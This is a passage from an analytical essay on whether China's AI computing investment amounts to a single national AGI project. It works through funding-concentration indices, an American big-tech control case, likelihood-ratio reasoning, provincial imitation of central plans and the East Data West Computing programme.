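In case B, each province keeps 7 billion for its own park and sends 3 billion to the same laboratory. There are still ten equal payers, but now each of the ten parks receives 7 per cent of the money and the laboratory receives 30 per cent. The HHI for recipients is therefore 10 × 0.0049 + 0.09 = 0.139, and the effective number is about 7.2. The laboratory receives more than four times as much as any park. The largest share shows this imbalance more clearly than the effective number, which makes the funding look fairly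 dispersed.

In case C, the central government pays ten builders for ten equal data centres in ten provinces, and one laboratory uses them all.

| Effective number by | Payer | Recipient | Site (province) | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: ten separate parks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Case B: parks plus one shared laboratory | 10 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Case C: central money, one laboratory | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

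The site figure for case B assumes that the laboratory is in one of the ten provinces and spends its money there, which gives that province 37 per cent. In case C, a foreign analyst working from satellite photographs or a list of construction contracts would get 10 per cent. To see how centralised the arrangement is, the analyst would need to know who the payer and the user are.

Even a complete table like this doesn't show who is in command, because funding shares don't measure whether somebody can override other claims on the money. In case A, each province may have decided for itself, or Beijing may have ordered all ten to build identical parks and kept the right to take them over. The effective number is 10 either way. In case B, the laboratory may have a patron in the Politburo, or ten provinces may each have wanted a stake in it just because it is the best in the country. In case C,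 the laboratory may have won a tender that the government will hold again in two years.

An index also depends on who counts as one holder. Suppose China Telecom, China Mobile and two provinces each pay a quarter of a project's cost. The effective number of payers is 4, but it drops to 2.7 if we count the two telecom companies as one payer because the central state controls both. Since neither count is wrong, an analyst could choose whichever suited the argument.

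Measured concentration can differ greatly between existing stock and new purchases. If ten sites each have 10 billion yuan of equipment and the next 20 billion all goes to one of them, the effective number of sites falls only from 10 to 8 by total stock, but is 1 by new spending.

### Between provinces and within them

The Theil index is less intuitive than the effective number, but it has an advantage for a country with several layers of government. Conceição, Galbraith and Bradford (2000), in *The Theil Index in Sequences of Nested and Hierarchic Grouping Structures*, show that it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, as long as every place belongs to one group only. For cities grouped into provinces,

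T = Σ S·ln(S·N/n) + Σ S·T(province)

where S is a province's share of the money, n is its number of cities, N is the number of cities in the country, and T(province) is the Theil index among that province's own cities. The first sum is the part between provinces. The second is the part within them, which gives more weight to provinces with more money.

For example, a country might have ten provinces with five cities each. If every province gets the same amount and spends it all in its capital, the part between provinces is zero and the part within them is ln 5, or 1.61. If one province gets everything and divides it evenly among its cities, the part between provinces is ln 10, or 2.30, and the part within them is zero. We would expect the first pattern if provincial leaders favoured their capitals. The second would suggest that somebody favoured one province over the rest, or that the province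 had some advantage such as cheap power.

Case B falls in between. If each province spreads its own 7 billion evenly over its five cities and the laboratory is in one city, the index is 0.62, of which 0.26 comes from inequality between provinces and 0.36 from inequality within the laboratory's province. An analyst with only provincial totals would miss more than half of the inequality that the laboratory caused. Conceição and Ferreira point out that inequality between groups is only a lower bound on total inequality. A low figure from provincial data is therefore weak evidence that China's AI money is dispersed.

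### The American control case

We know that a single authority ran each of the historical projects, so we also need a case where we know that none did, to see whether the spending looks different. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta make a good control because they are among the world's biggest buyers of AI equipment and compete with one another. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their capital spending plans for 2026 as of the end of October. The shares below use the midpoint of each range.

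| Company | Planned spending, 2026 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 30.1% | 0.091 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 27.4% | 0.075 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 23.3% | 0.054 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 19.2% | 0.037 |
| Total | $720–740 billion | 100% | 0.257 |

The effective number is 1/0.257, or about 3.9, and it stays at 3.9 wherever Alphabet's and Meta's spending falls within their ranges. On the Justice Department's scale, 0.257 is about 2,570 points, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. By this measure the four companies' spending is much more concentrated than that of the ten provinces in case A, although nobody can order Amazon to give its chips to Meta.

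Their plans also moved together. In January the four expected to spend a little over $640 billion in total, and by October all four had raised their plans. This is probably because the companies see the same demand for AI and are afraid of falling behind one another, though a foreign analyst who knew nothing else about the United States might suspect a national programme.

The control's effective number of 3.9 is unsurprising, because the analyst chose four companies for being large and four holders can't give more than 4. Adding SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report, raises the number to 4.6. The money also comes from the companies and their investors, so the case can't show how a government with many budgets would behave. It does show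 that high concentration and parallel timing can both occur without a common command.

### Faults in the data

The most common fault in discussions of AI funding is to treat announced sums as spent. By the end of September the four companies had spent about $515 billion, and more than $200 billion of their plans for the year had not yet been spent. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had told investors to expect over $50 billion of spending in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion. Microsoft also cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, which *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (Mint, 2026) attributes to delays in computing capacity that it was renting from other companies. A five-year pledge like the Bank of China's is far harder to check than the plans of these listed companies, which report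 every quarter.

Measuring third-quarter spending instead of plans lowers the effective number from 3.9 to 3.7, because Amazon accounted for $78.7 billion of the $210 billion that the four companies spent. The *Financial Times* figure for Amazon, as reported by Finance.ua, was $75.8 billion. The difference is probably finance leases, a way of paying for equipment over time, which Fitzgerald includes.

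Double counting is a bigger danger with Chinese guidance funds, because they invest in one another. Suppose a national fund puts 10 billion yuan into a provincial fund, which adds 10 billion of its own. The provincial fund puts all 20 billion into a city fund, which adds another 10 billion and invests the full 30 billion in a company. The governments would announce funds of 10, 20 and 30 billion, or 60 billion in total, but the company would receive only 30 billion. The announced sizes would also make the city look like the source of half the money, although the three governments contributed equally.

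Something similar can happen in America. Meta has committed to pay 20 per cent of the $41 billion expected cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will then lease them. Fitzgerald says he doesn't know whether Meta's 20 per cent will appear in its reported capital spending. Adding the full cost of the buildings to that reported spending might therefore count about $8 billion twice.

Definitions of AI spending vary as well. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. If we count only that proportion of Amazon's plan for 2026, Alphabet becomes the biggest spender but the effective number stays at 3.9, so an index may not reflect a change of leader. Definitions are a bigger problem for pledges like the Bank of China's, which groups chips with low-altitude aviation.

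Then there is money that nobody publishes. If a fraction h of all spending is secret and goes to one hidden recipient, the true index is

HHI(true) = (1 − h)² × HHI(published) + h²

Suppose the published accounts look like case A, with an effective number of 10. A secret laboratory with another 30 billion yuan would lower the true figure to 8.9, and one with 100 billion would lower it to 3.6. The published figure would still be 10 in both cases, just as the American military budget of 1944 showed $100 under a heading that was helping to pay for the atomic bomb. An analyst can use the formula to calculate how much money would have to be hidden to change the conclusion, but not how much is actually hidden. The analyst can then ask whether a project of the required size could escape notice.

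### What a piece of evidence is worth

Even with good figures, we would still have to decide how far they should change our minds. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles on this problem that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he advises them to draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then look for "diagnostic" evidence, which helps to tell the hypotheses apart. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine describe this as perhaps the best known of the structured methods for intelligence analysis. In the closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warns analysts not to be impressed by how much evidence supports their favoured view, since the same evidence may fit other views too.

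A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. The table applies likelihood ratios to the four hypotheses about China, and all of its percentages are invented.

| Invented chance of seeing this evidence | Single project | Managed portfolio | Diffuse subsidy | Commercial race |
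|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given province publishes a plan for AI computing centres | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half of all new AI chips go to one user | 60% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| An official order moves chips from one laboratory to a rival | 30% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The provincial plan is the evidence that a single project is most likely to produce, but it barely helps show that one exists, because provinces would probably publish such plans anyway. Its likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2. The order to move chips is much less likely to turn up, even if there is a single project, but it is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 30/3, or 10.

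To use a ratio, we multiply it by the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand. Suppose we start with a 5 per cent chance of a single project, which is another invented number. The odds are then 1 to 19. A ratio of 10 makes them 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34 per cent. Strong evidence can therefore turn a remote possibility into a serious one and still leave it less likely than not. If we searched and found no such order, the ratio would be 70/97, and the 5 per cent would fall only to 3.7 per cent.

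The middle row is harder to interpret because its ratio depends on the alternative. The ratio is 12 compared with diffuse subsidy but only 2 compared with a commercial race, since a successful company might buy half the chips with its own money. If the three alternatives are equally likely, their average is 15 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the initial probability of 5 per cent rises to about 17 per cent. If a commercial race is the only serious alternative, it rises to about 10 per cent. Two analysts who agree about every number in the row could therefore still disagree about how strongly a concentration of users supports a single project, because they consider different alternatives likely.

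Heuer also notes that an analyst who never thinks of the correct hypothesis will not arrive at it. That applies here because the calculation divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, and China's actual arrangement may be a mixture that isn't on the list.

### Ten plans or one

The easiest mistake to make with likelihood ratios is counting the same evidence more than once. Ten provinces might each publish a plan for AI computing centres, and each plan might be very weak evidence of a single project, with a ratio of 1.2. If the plans were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 6.2. That would raise the odds of a single project from 1:19 to 6.2:19, and its probability from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent.

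But provinces often copy central plans. Suppose all ten were following one document from Beijing. Once we know that the document exists and that the first province has copied it, we expect the other nine to do the same whether or not there is a single project. We can multiply the ratios only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted, so the nine later plans each have a ratio of about 1. The ten plans together have a ratio of about 1.2, which raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

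The truth probably lies between these extremes, since provinces adapt what they copy. If each plan after the first had a ratio of 1.02, the ten together would bring the probability to about 7 per cent. The exact figure matters less than how quickly the plans' combined effect shrinks when they have a common origin. The same applies to ten news articles that repeat one agency report.

An analyst can partly judge how independent the plans are by comparing their dates and wording with those of the central document. If the same paragraph appears in all ten plans, the nine repeats add almost no evidence. A province's own additions, such as a budget nobody required or money for a laboratory in another province, need a separate likelihood ratio.

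## Why provinces fund the same things at the same time

Chinese provinces copy central plans partly because their leaders gain from doing so. A provincial leader who backs an industry that Beijing has just named as a priority may win promotion, central money or both, and leaders of other provinces have the same incentives. From abroad, this can look like a single national project even if nobody in Beijing decides which laboratories get chips.

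### How one priority becomes many projects

The process usually starts with a central document. An important one for computing was the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which MIIT and other central bodies issued in 2023. It called for expanding the country's computing power, especially for AI, and an appendix set targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A national target doesn't specify who will meet it, so a provincial leader can win credit by offering to build more than neighbouring provinces.

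Provinces and cities then write their own plans and attach money to them. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, has a plan for 2026 to 2028 that makes AI a core industry. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the city subsidises computing, gives rebates on electricity and has a 2 billion yuan guidance fund, with priority for power and computing infrastructure. The fund has already paid out more than half of its money. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year, including 50 million for computing vouchers, and has a 3 billion yuan fund for information technology. Both articles read like advertisements for the cities, so they are good evidence of what local officials want to be seen doing.

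Much smaller places have joined in. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, *South China Morning Post*, 2026) describes a 5 billion yuan data centre in Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai. The authorities in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, to be ready by 2030. That is fifty times the size of Jiujiang's fund, though so far it is only an announcement.

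Local governments also need a replacement for property, which used to bring them land revenue and growth. The economist Sheng Songcheng and two co-authors argue in *Local Governments Should Avoid "Heavy Investment, Light Consumption" in AI* (2026) that many officials now expect computing centres to fill that role. Sheng and his co-authors doubt they will, because a centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen staff. Governments and the companies they own and borrow through make up about 35 per cent of investors in such centres. They pay with subsidies, special-purpose bonds and advances from those companies. In December 2024 the central government made this easier by letting provinces count bond money as a computing project's own capital, which helps the project borrow more. It also raised the ceiling on this use of bonds from 25 to 30 per cent.

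Several places then build the same thing. *United Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that in September 2021, before ChatGPT was released, an official research centre listed duplicate construction among the problems of China's AI computing centres. By the time Beijing calls for restraint, many local governments have a half-finished project and debts to repay, and stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

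### What the research shows about promotion and copying

*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) provides the classic evidence on officials' motives. It covers the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Li and Zhou concluded that the Party uses its control of appointments to make local leaders pursue growth.

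Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) challenged this in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, which found no evidence that strong growth had earned members of the Party's Central Committee a higher rank. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected mattered more. The link looks firmer at lower levels. *Incentive or Selection?*, a study of leaders in 335 cities between 1999 and 2009, found that faster growth relative to other places raised the chance of promotion. As the title suggests, the prospect of promotion may drive officials to seek growth, or the Party may simply be picking out the abler ones.

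The argument about AI can hold even if promotion does not depend strictly on growth. Officials only need to believe that a large new data centre will impress their superiors, or that having no AI plan will look bad. An official who expects to move on in a few years may also care less about the debt.

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) examines how closely local governments follow the centre. The researchers used large language models to read 3 million documents issued by central, provincial and city governments between 2000 and 2022. The models classed about 770,000 of these as industrial policy and recorded which industries they targeted. The researchers then recorded whether each city had a policy aimed at each industry in each year. On average, a city targeted only 7 per cent of industries in a year, so its choices are somewhat informative.

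One study compared cities' funding choices with those of their province and the central government, up to six years earlier and later. The match was strongest in the same year. Cities followed their own province more closely than they followed Beijing, and provinces followed Beijing more closely than cities did, as we would expect if officials try to please the level directly above them. Poorer cities and cities with more rivals in the same province followed more closely. Cities whose leaders had personal ties to the provincial leadership, such as a shared home town or university, followed less closely.

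The pattern changed in 2013, soon after Xi took power. Before then, once the economists allowed for the province's choice of industries, the central government's choice had little detectable connection with a city's. Afterwards the connection was clearly positive. They also found that policies can spread without instruction from above, because leaders who move to a new city tend to support the industries their previous city supported.

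Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are descriptive. A city may target the same industry as its province because both have noticed the same new technology. The data also measure documents and give little information about sums of money. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only a secret programme could explain a wave of matching local AI plans.

According to Luo, in *Landscape of Central–Local Dynamics in China's Policy Universe*, the central government was the first to introduce only 18 per cent of some 116,000 policies. But the average central policy reached 15.74 prefectures (the tier of government that includes most cities) within three years, while a local one spread to only 3.76 others. Foreign observers are far more likely to notice a policy that spreads widely than one that three or four cities share, so central policies are heavily overrepresented among those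 they see. This can make China look more centrally directed than it is.

In the same study, a central document and the local documents that followed it had an average similarity of 0.141, on a scale where identical texts score 1. But local governments became twice as likely to repeat central directives word for word after 2013, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy*, VoxChina's summary of the study. So identical paragraphs in provincial AI plans may be better evidence of how officials now write than of who controls the computers.

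### Electric cars and fast trains

The electric-vehicle boom followed the same course a few years earlier. Local governments competed to attract carmakers, and Neta Auto used their subsidies to set up factories in several parts of the country. Some of the places that courted it had no experience making cars and no location advantage, but their officials wanted the achievement on their records. Neta lost 18.3 billion yuan in three years, according to a *United Daily News* article that draws on a Chinese state television investigation. By July 2025 Premier Li Qiang was promising to curb "irrational competition" in the industry.

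China has run other industries very differently. Chen and Tang's *When China's Industrial Policy Works* compares the car industry with high-speed rail. The Ministry of Railways could centralise purchasing, bargain with foreign suppliers, set technical standards and make manufacturers, local governments and research institutes work together. Ministries, industry associations and local governments shared responsibility for the car industry, and no single body had those powers.

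The railways had a single buyer that could refuse a train, which was a better sign of tight organisation than the number of supportive local governments. An analyst who only counted those governments might have judged the car industry more tightly organised than the railways. For AI, the equivalent would be a body that could refuse a province its data centre or tell the province which laboratory must be allowed to use it.

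### False signs of a single project

Dozens of local governments starting to fund AI at once is weak evidence of a common command, because they do the same with other technologies. In August 2026 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* counted the provinces that had proposed to develop various industries of the future. Almost all had named hydrogen, 29 biomanufacturing and more than 20 "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Few people would infer from this that China has a single national hydrogen project. These local surges lack a division of labour. Apollo's contractors also worked at the same time, but one made the lunar module while another made the first stage of the rocket. Chinese cities are often building the same kind of computing centre as their neighbours, with no plan for how the centres will fit together.

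Shared vocabulary is just as weak a sign of a single national project. Jiujiang, Hohhot and the far-western region of Xinjiang all promote "green" computing. Remina (2026) describes Xinjiang as an important participant in East Data West Computing, the central programme that steers data centres towards eight national hubs, but Xinjiang is not one of those hubs. It probably uses the programme's language partly to gain inclusion, since a region that wants central support has to show how it fits a central plan.

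Once the Politburo had used the Chinese term for "AGI", local officials had a reason to put it in the names of programmes and competitions. The Chinese term has a looser meaning than "AGI", so a city can apply it to a customer-service model without misleading anyone. Using the same term does not require Jiujiang to give any of its chips to Hohhot.

The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports that in July the NDRC cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan, or about $600 billion, in new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Even a total that large does not amount to a single project if many separate investors are spending the money.

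But some of the money may be more centralised than this suggests. In June, Bloomberg reported a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, according to *United Daily News*' *China to Spend 2 Trillion Yuan on AI Data Centres* (2026). Central borrowing and national industrial funds would provide most of the money, supplemented by bank loans and private capital, and state telecom companies would run most of the centres. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and described the plan as preliminary. If it goes ahead, funding and operation would be much more centralised, so we should not attribute all the spending to provinces copying each other.

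Even then, somebody has to decide who uses a network. According to official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second), and a national trial platform could schedule work on 110,000 petaflops. That is about 7 per cent of the total, if the two figures count the same kind of machine. Even this small part was meant to serve the economy, scientific research and government services.

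Common suppliers are harder to dismiss as evidence, because a single project would need to control its supply of chips. Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese firms, including Huawei, would have to provide at least 80 per cent of the planned network's technology. Yet American export controls and Beijing's preference for domestic chips leave local governments with few suppliers, so unrelated buyers will often choose the same ones. A single project would also have first claim on the suppliers' output, as General Groves had with his AAA rating. A leaked order for Huawei to delay deliveries to one customer in favour of another would therefore be better evidence than many purchases from Huawei.

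A shared location can wrongly suggest a single project. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind and solar power, had attracted 89 data-centre projects by the end of June 2026, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan, according to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *Xi Jinping Visits Ulanqab* (2026). The companies there include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which compete with one another, and Apple also has a data centre there. On a satellite photograph, the cluster might still look like the development zone in *AI 2027*.

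### Beijing's objections

The central government has complained about this duplication for years. In March 2024 *Economic Daily* warned local governments not to rush into new industries and then abandon them all at once. In January 2025 the State Council's General Office told local governments not to set up investment funds to lure companies to their areas. Only a month earlier, the central government had made it easier to finance computing projects with bonds. Early in 2026 the NDRC and other ministries added rules on where government funds should invest.

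Xi himself complained about this in July 2025, at a conference on urban policy. He said new projects were always the same few things (AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles) and asked whether every province had to develop its industry in these directions. Bloomberg called such bluntness rare, according to *Liberty Times*' *Xi Jinping Questions Whether Every Province Should Develop AI and Electric Vehicles* (2025). According to the Bengali outlet *Bongshomoy*, the *Financial Times* reported that Xi also said officials should be judged by the debts they leave as well as by growth and the number of big projects. If that report is accurate, Xi thinks the incentives Li and Zhou described still influence officials, whatever the statistics show about promotion.

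In January 2026 he told the Politburo that China should make full use of its system for mobilising national resources and take extraordinary measures against technological bottlenecks. In the same speech he told local governments not to follow trends blindly and "burn money", *Sing Tao Headline* reported when the text appeared in the spring. He evidently sees central direction of a few difficult technologies as compatible with restraint in the provinces. His list of priority industries included robots and quantum technology, but not AGI.

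On 12 September 2026 *Economic Daily* criticised local governments for investing in AI because others were, and for using how quickly a project opened as a measure of political success. It called on them to drop rules that protected local firms and to coordinate, treating the whole country as a single chessboard.

On a visit to Ulanqab on 16 October, Xi said his biggest worry about the leading new industries was disorderly development, in which everybody rushes in and finally scatters. An article by He Bingbing, who teaches at a provincial Party school, quotes the remark and praises Ulanqab for building what suits its climate and power supply. The official account of the visit in *Lianhe Zaobao* is much more encouraging. In it, Xi calls the industry's prospects broad and tells officials to finish the next projects on schedule. A local leader could take the visit as a warning against rushing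 in or as encouragement to build.

*Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, published the most specific criticism on 25 November. It said some local governments had grabbed land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry and had bought chips without considering who would use them. Their computing centres had ended up with low- and mid-range chips that could not meet the demands of large AI models. Centres that failed to find customers could burden local state companies with debt and even cause financial trouble. *Study Times* still expected the industry to grow, and wanted the market to play the decisive role in allocating resources.

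### Weak control, or a prelude to consolidation?

These warnings may mean that the central government cannot make the provinces stop. Xi's words in Ulanqab closely resemble what *Economic Daily* had written two and a half years earlier, and Beijing would hardly need to repeat the warnings so often if the first ones had worked. The newspaper commentaries often echo Xi, so they are not independent confirmation, but their repetition is part of the evidence.

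Fang and colleagues found that cities have followed the central government more closely since 2013, which this reading has to explain. Perhaps local governments obey when Beijing encourages an industry, because doing so brings them projects and money, but resist when it asks them to hold back. The study cannot settle this because it tested only whether a city supported the same industries as the governments above it, not whether it gave up a data centre when told to.

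On the other reading, the warnings prepare for consolidation. In May 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees the semiconductor strategy, called for stronger planning from the top and a national network to integrate scattered computing resources, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). In July a "core node" of a national supercomputing network opened in Zhengzhou, with more than 100,000 AI chips available to outside users, according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026). A week before Xi's trip to Ulanqab, the Party and the State Council issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network. In November a roadmap from three central agencies set a target for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, according to bdnews24's *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and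 computing networks in focus* (2026).

This kind of consolidation is far from a single AGI project. The Zhengzhou node is supposed to match supply with demand, and Ding asked for a "market-oriented" approach that would meet diverse needs. Similarly, an electricity grid pools the output of many power stations without controlling how customers use the power. But if the network worked, it would give Beijing a tool it now mostly lacks, because whoever schedules the machines could put one laboratory's work ahead of everyone else's.

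Technology could make it easier to train one model across distant data centres. Liu Yunjie, a leading Chinese network scientist, cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training at one site. *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* (Ginger River Review, 2026) summarises his article, in which he argues for building a network to link such sites. The result needs independent confirmation, especially for the largest models. If it held up, scattered data centres would be weaker evidence against a single project than they are today.

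The two readings can both be right. Weak control explains why so much duplicate capacity exists, and the new network is an attempt to reduce it. So far the evidence for weak control is stronger, because it concerns what local governments have already built, while most of the evidence for consolidation consists of plans. The second reading would be much more convincing if Beijing began to punish duplication, since that would at least show it could refuse local projects. Sheng and his co-authors propose issuing a red alert for any area that uses less than 30 per cent of its computing power, stopping approval of new centres there and cutting its bond quota for the following year.

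### Competition as a way to find winners

Some people think Beijing should not stop provinces from funding the same industries. Central officials cannot know in advance which city will build a good AI industry, so it may be better to let many try. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Local Industrial Policy in China* attributes much of China's industrial strength to competition between regions, which attracted firms, created industrial clusters and expanded supply. For example, China became the world's largest producer of electric vehicles, despite the money lost on the carmaker Neta.

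Evidence also suggests that the central government is no better than local governments at choosing industries. Stanford SCCEI's *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a research summary, reports that central policies were no more likely than local ones to target industries with high growth potential. For example, central directives pushed wind farms into provinces with too little wind. The researchers estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost industrial output, and that the costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits. That figure is less certain than the wind farm example because it depends on a model of what local governments would have done otherwise.

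Competition identifies winners only if the places competing try different things and the losers stop. Fang and colleagues found that copying the industries of pioneering cities was often ineffective or even counterproductive, and that the follower cities were worse at choosing industries and policy tools that suited them. Industrial policies brought many more firms into the favoured industries, but their connection with productivity was weak and mixed. Cities in the same province that had similar policies also tended to protect their own firms from one another, which can let a firm survive for years without showing that it is any good.

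AI computing centres also lose their value faster than car factories. Sheng and his co-authors put the useful life of AI infrastructure at only three to five years, so a centre that spends two years looking for customers has lost much of its value. Competition between provinces may still produce better local services or a new way of using cheap power. But a government that believed AGI was close, and that its own project had to get there first, would find it hard to let the provinces spend those years finding out what works. It could tolerate the waste more easily if its leading laboratories did not want the chips the provinces were buying. According to *Study Times*, those chips were often too weak for large models.

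## The data-centre build-out and East Data West Computing

East Data West Computing is Beijing's main attempt to decide where data centres should go. Its planners wanted to process data from the rich, crowded east on machines in the interior, where land is cheap and there is plenty of wind and sunshine. Central agencies designed the programme and chose its locations, so if China were gathering computing power for a single AGI project, we might expect to find it at these sites.

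### A provincial idea that Beijing took up

The programme grew out of Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west. The Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* traces it to the Gui'an New Area, a development zone that the provincial leader Li Zhanshu proposed in 2011, before he became Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Guizhou had hydropower and a cool climate, and it exempted data centres from tax for five years. Tencent, Huawei, Apple and all three state telecom companies went there. In May 2021 the NDRC, MIIT and two other central agencies turned the idea into a national plan, and the programme launched in February 2022.

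The planners' aims had little to do with frontier AI. The 2021 plan, published a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, gave Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia work that didn't need an immediate response, such as offline analysis and backup storage. In *Oceans of data lift all boats*, written in 2022 for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Groenewegen-Lau compared the programme with China's water-diversion and high-speed rail projects. He thought Beijing wanted to spread the digital economy beyond the coast and run it on renewable power.

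Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, identifies the use of surplus renewable power as a newer motive. Inner Mongolia and other western regions produce more wind and solar power than they can use, and the national energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as a new source of demand for the surplus. A government with these aims would have good reasons to put enormous data centres in the west even if it had no interest in AGI.

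### Which hubs are really in the west

The eight hubs are Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Irene and Nick's ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* (July 2026) points out that only the last four are remote. The first three cover the country's richest urban regions, and Chengdu and Chongqing are the two biggest cities in the west.

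Within the hubs, the planners marked out ten clusters where they wanted data centres built. The eastern clusters are a short way from the big cities. Zhangjiakou borders Beijing, Shaoguan is in northern Guangdong, and Wuhu is up the Yangtze from Shanghai, in Anhui province. The central agencies' choice of Wuhu is weak evidence of centralisation, because a commercial developer might well have chosen it too. It belongs to the Yangtze Delta hub and is within reach of Shanghai's companies. Its selection also doesn't show who rents the machines there.

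ChinaTalk also doubts that cheap western power justifies the distance. The NDRC defended the programme partly by saying that electricity can account for 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. ChinaTalk cites a colleague's estimate that electricity makes up only about 5 per cent of a large AI data centre's total cost over three years, because the chips and the building cost so much more. If the estimate is right, the economic case for moving AI work west is weaker than it looked in 2021, when the planners had ordinary data storage in mind.

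### Where the capacity is

In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, published data on where China's data centres are. According to ChinaTalk, the top ten locations in order are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of these are in the coastal east and only two, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are in the west. Eight of the ten are at least partly in a national hub, but Gansu and Ningxia, which are each a hub, are not in the top ten.

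The ranking as ChinaTalk reproduces it doesn't give each province's share of capacity, so we can't calculate an HHI or an effective number of provinces from it. Hebei might have twice as much capacity as Guangdong or only slightly more.

Shares are available for larger regions. *Making 500 Intelligent Computing Centres “Useful and Profitable”* (Guo, 2026), by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, gives official figures for AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 and market estimates of where the demand is.

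| Region | Share of AI computing capacity | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

The HHI for the four regions is 0.43, which gives an effective number of 2.3. That is fairly concentrated for four holders. The effective number of provinces could be anywhere from 2.3, if each region had all its capacity in one province, to about 24, if each region spread its capacity evenly over its provinces, and no published figure rules out either end of that range.

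These shares also suggest that "fake" is too strong a word for the programme. ChinaTalk's own article puts 80 per cent of China's computing power in the east in 2022. The later figure of 56 per cent covers only AI computing and may use different regional boundaries, but a fall of that size would be a big shift in four years. The west's share of the country's AI capacity is now about three times its share of estimated demand.

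Ma's map, built from public sources, puts the largest clusters of data centres in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. This seems to contradict a ranking that leaves Ningxia out of the top ten, unless the two are based on different measures. A province with one gigantic site can have less total capacity than a province with dozens of medium-sized ones. Ma's kind of map is probably more useful to an analyst looking for a single project, because a single laboratory would prefer one gigantic site.

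### Who builds and who pays

Central agencies planned the hubs but left most of the funding to others. In 2022 the NDRC estimated that building the clusters would cost about 400 billion yuan a year, according to Groenewegen-Lau, when the whole data-centre industry had an annual turnover of 150 billion. By August 2024 the government had put in 44 billion yuan and total investment had passed 200 billion, the Jamestown Foundation reports. At the annual rate the NDRC estimated, total investment would have reached about a trillion yuan by then.

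Direct government money thus made up no more than 22 per cent of the total. Groenewegen-Lau expected the three state telecom companies to invest a considerable part of the rest. In April 2022, for instance, Ningxia approved data centre projects worth about 1 billion yuan in the city of Zhongwei, led by those three companies and a state broadcasting company.

Guo divides the operators of China's computing centres into four groups. The telecom companies have 28 per cent of the market, public cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent 25 per cent, and specialised computing firms 22 per cent. Platforms owned by local governments have the remaining quarter or so. State-owned operators therefore have more than half of the market, but the local platforms answer to cities and provinces first, and an order from Beijing to all three telecom companies would cover little more than a quarter of the market.

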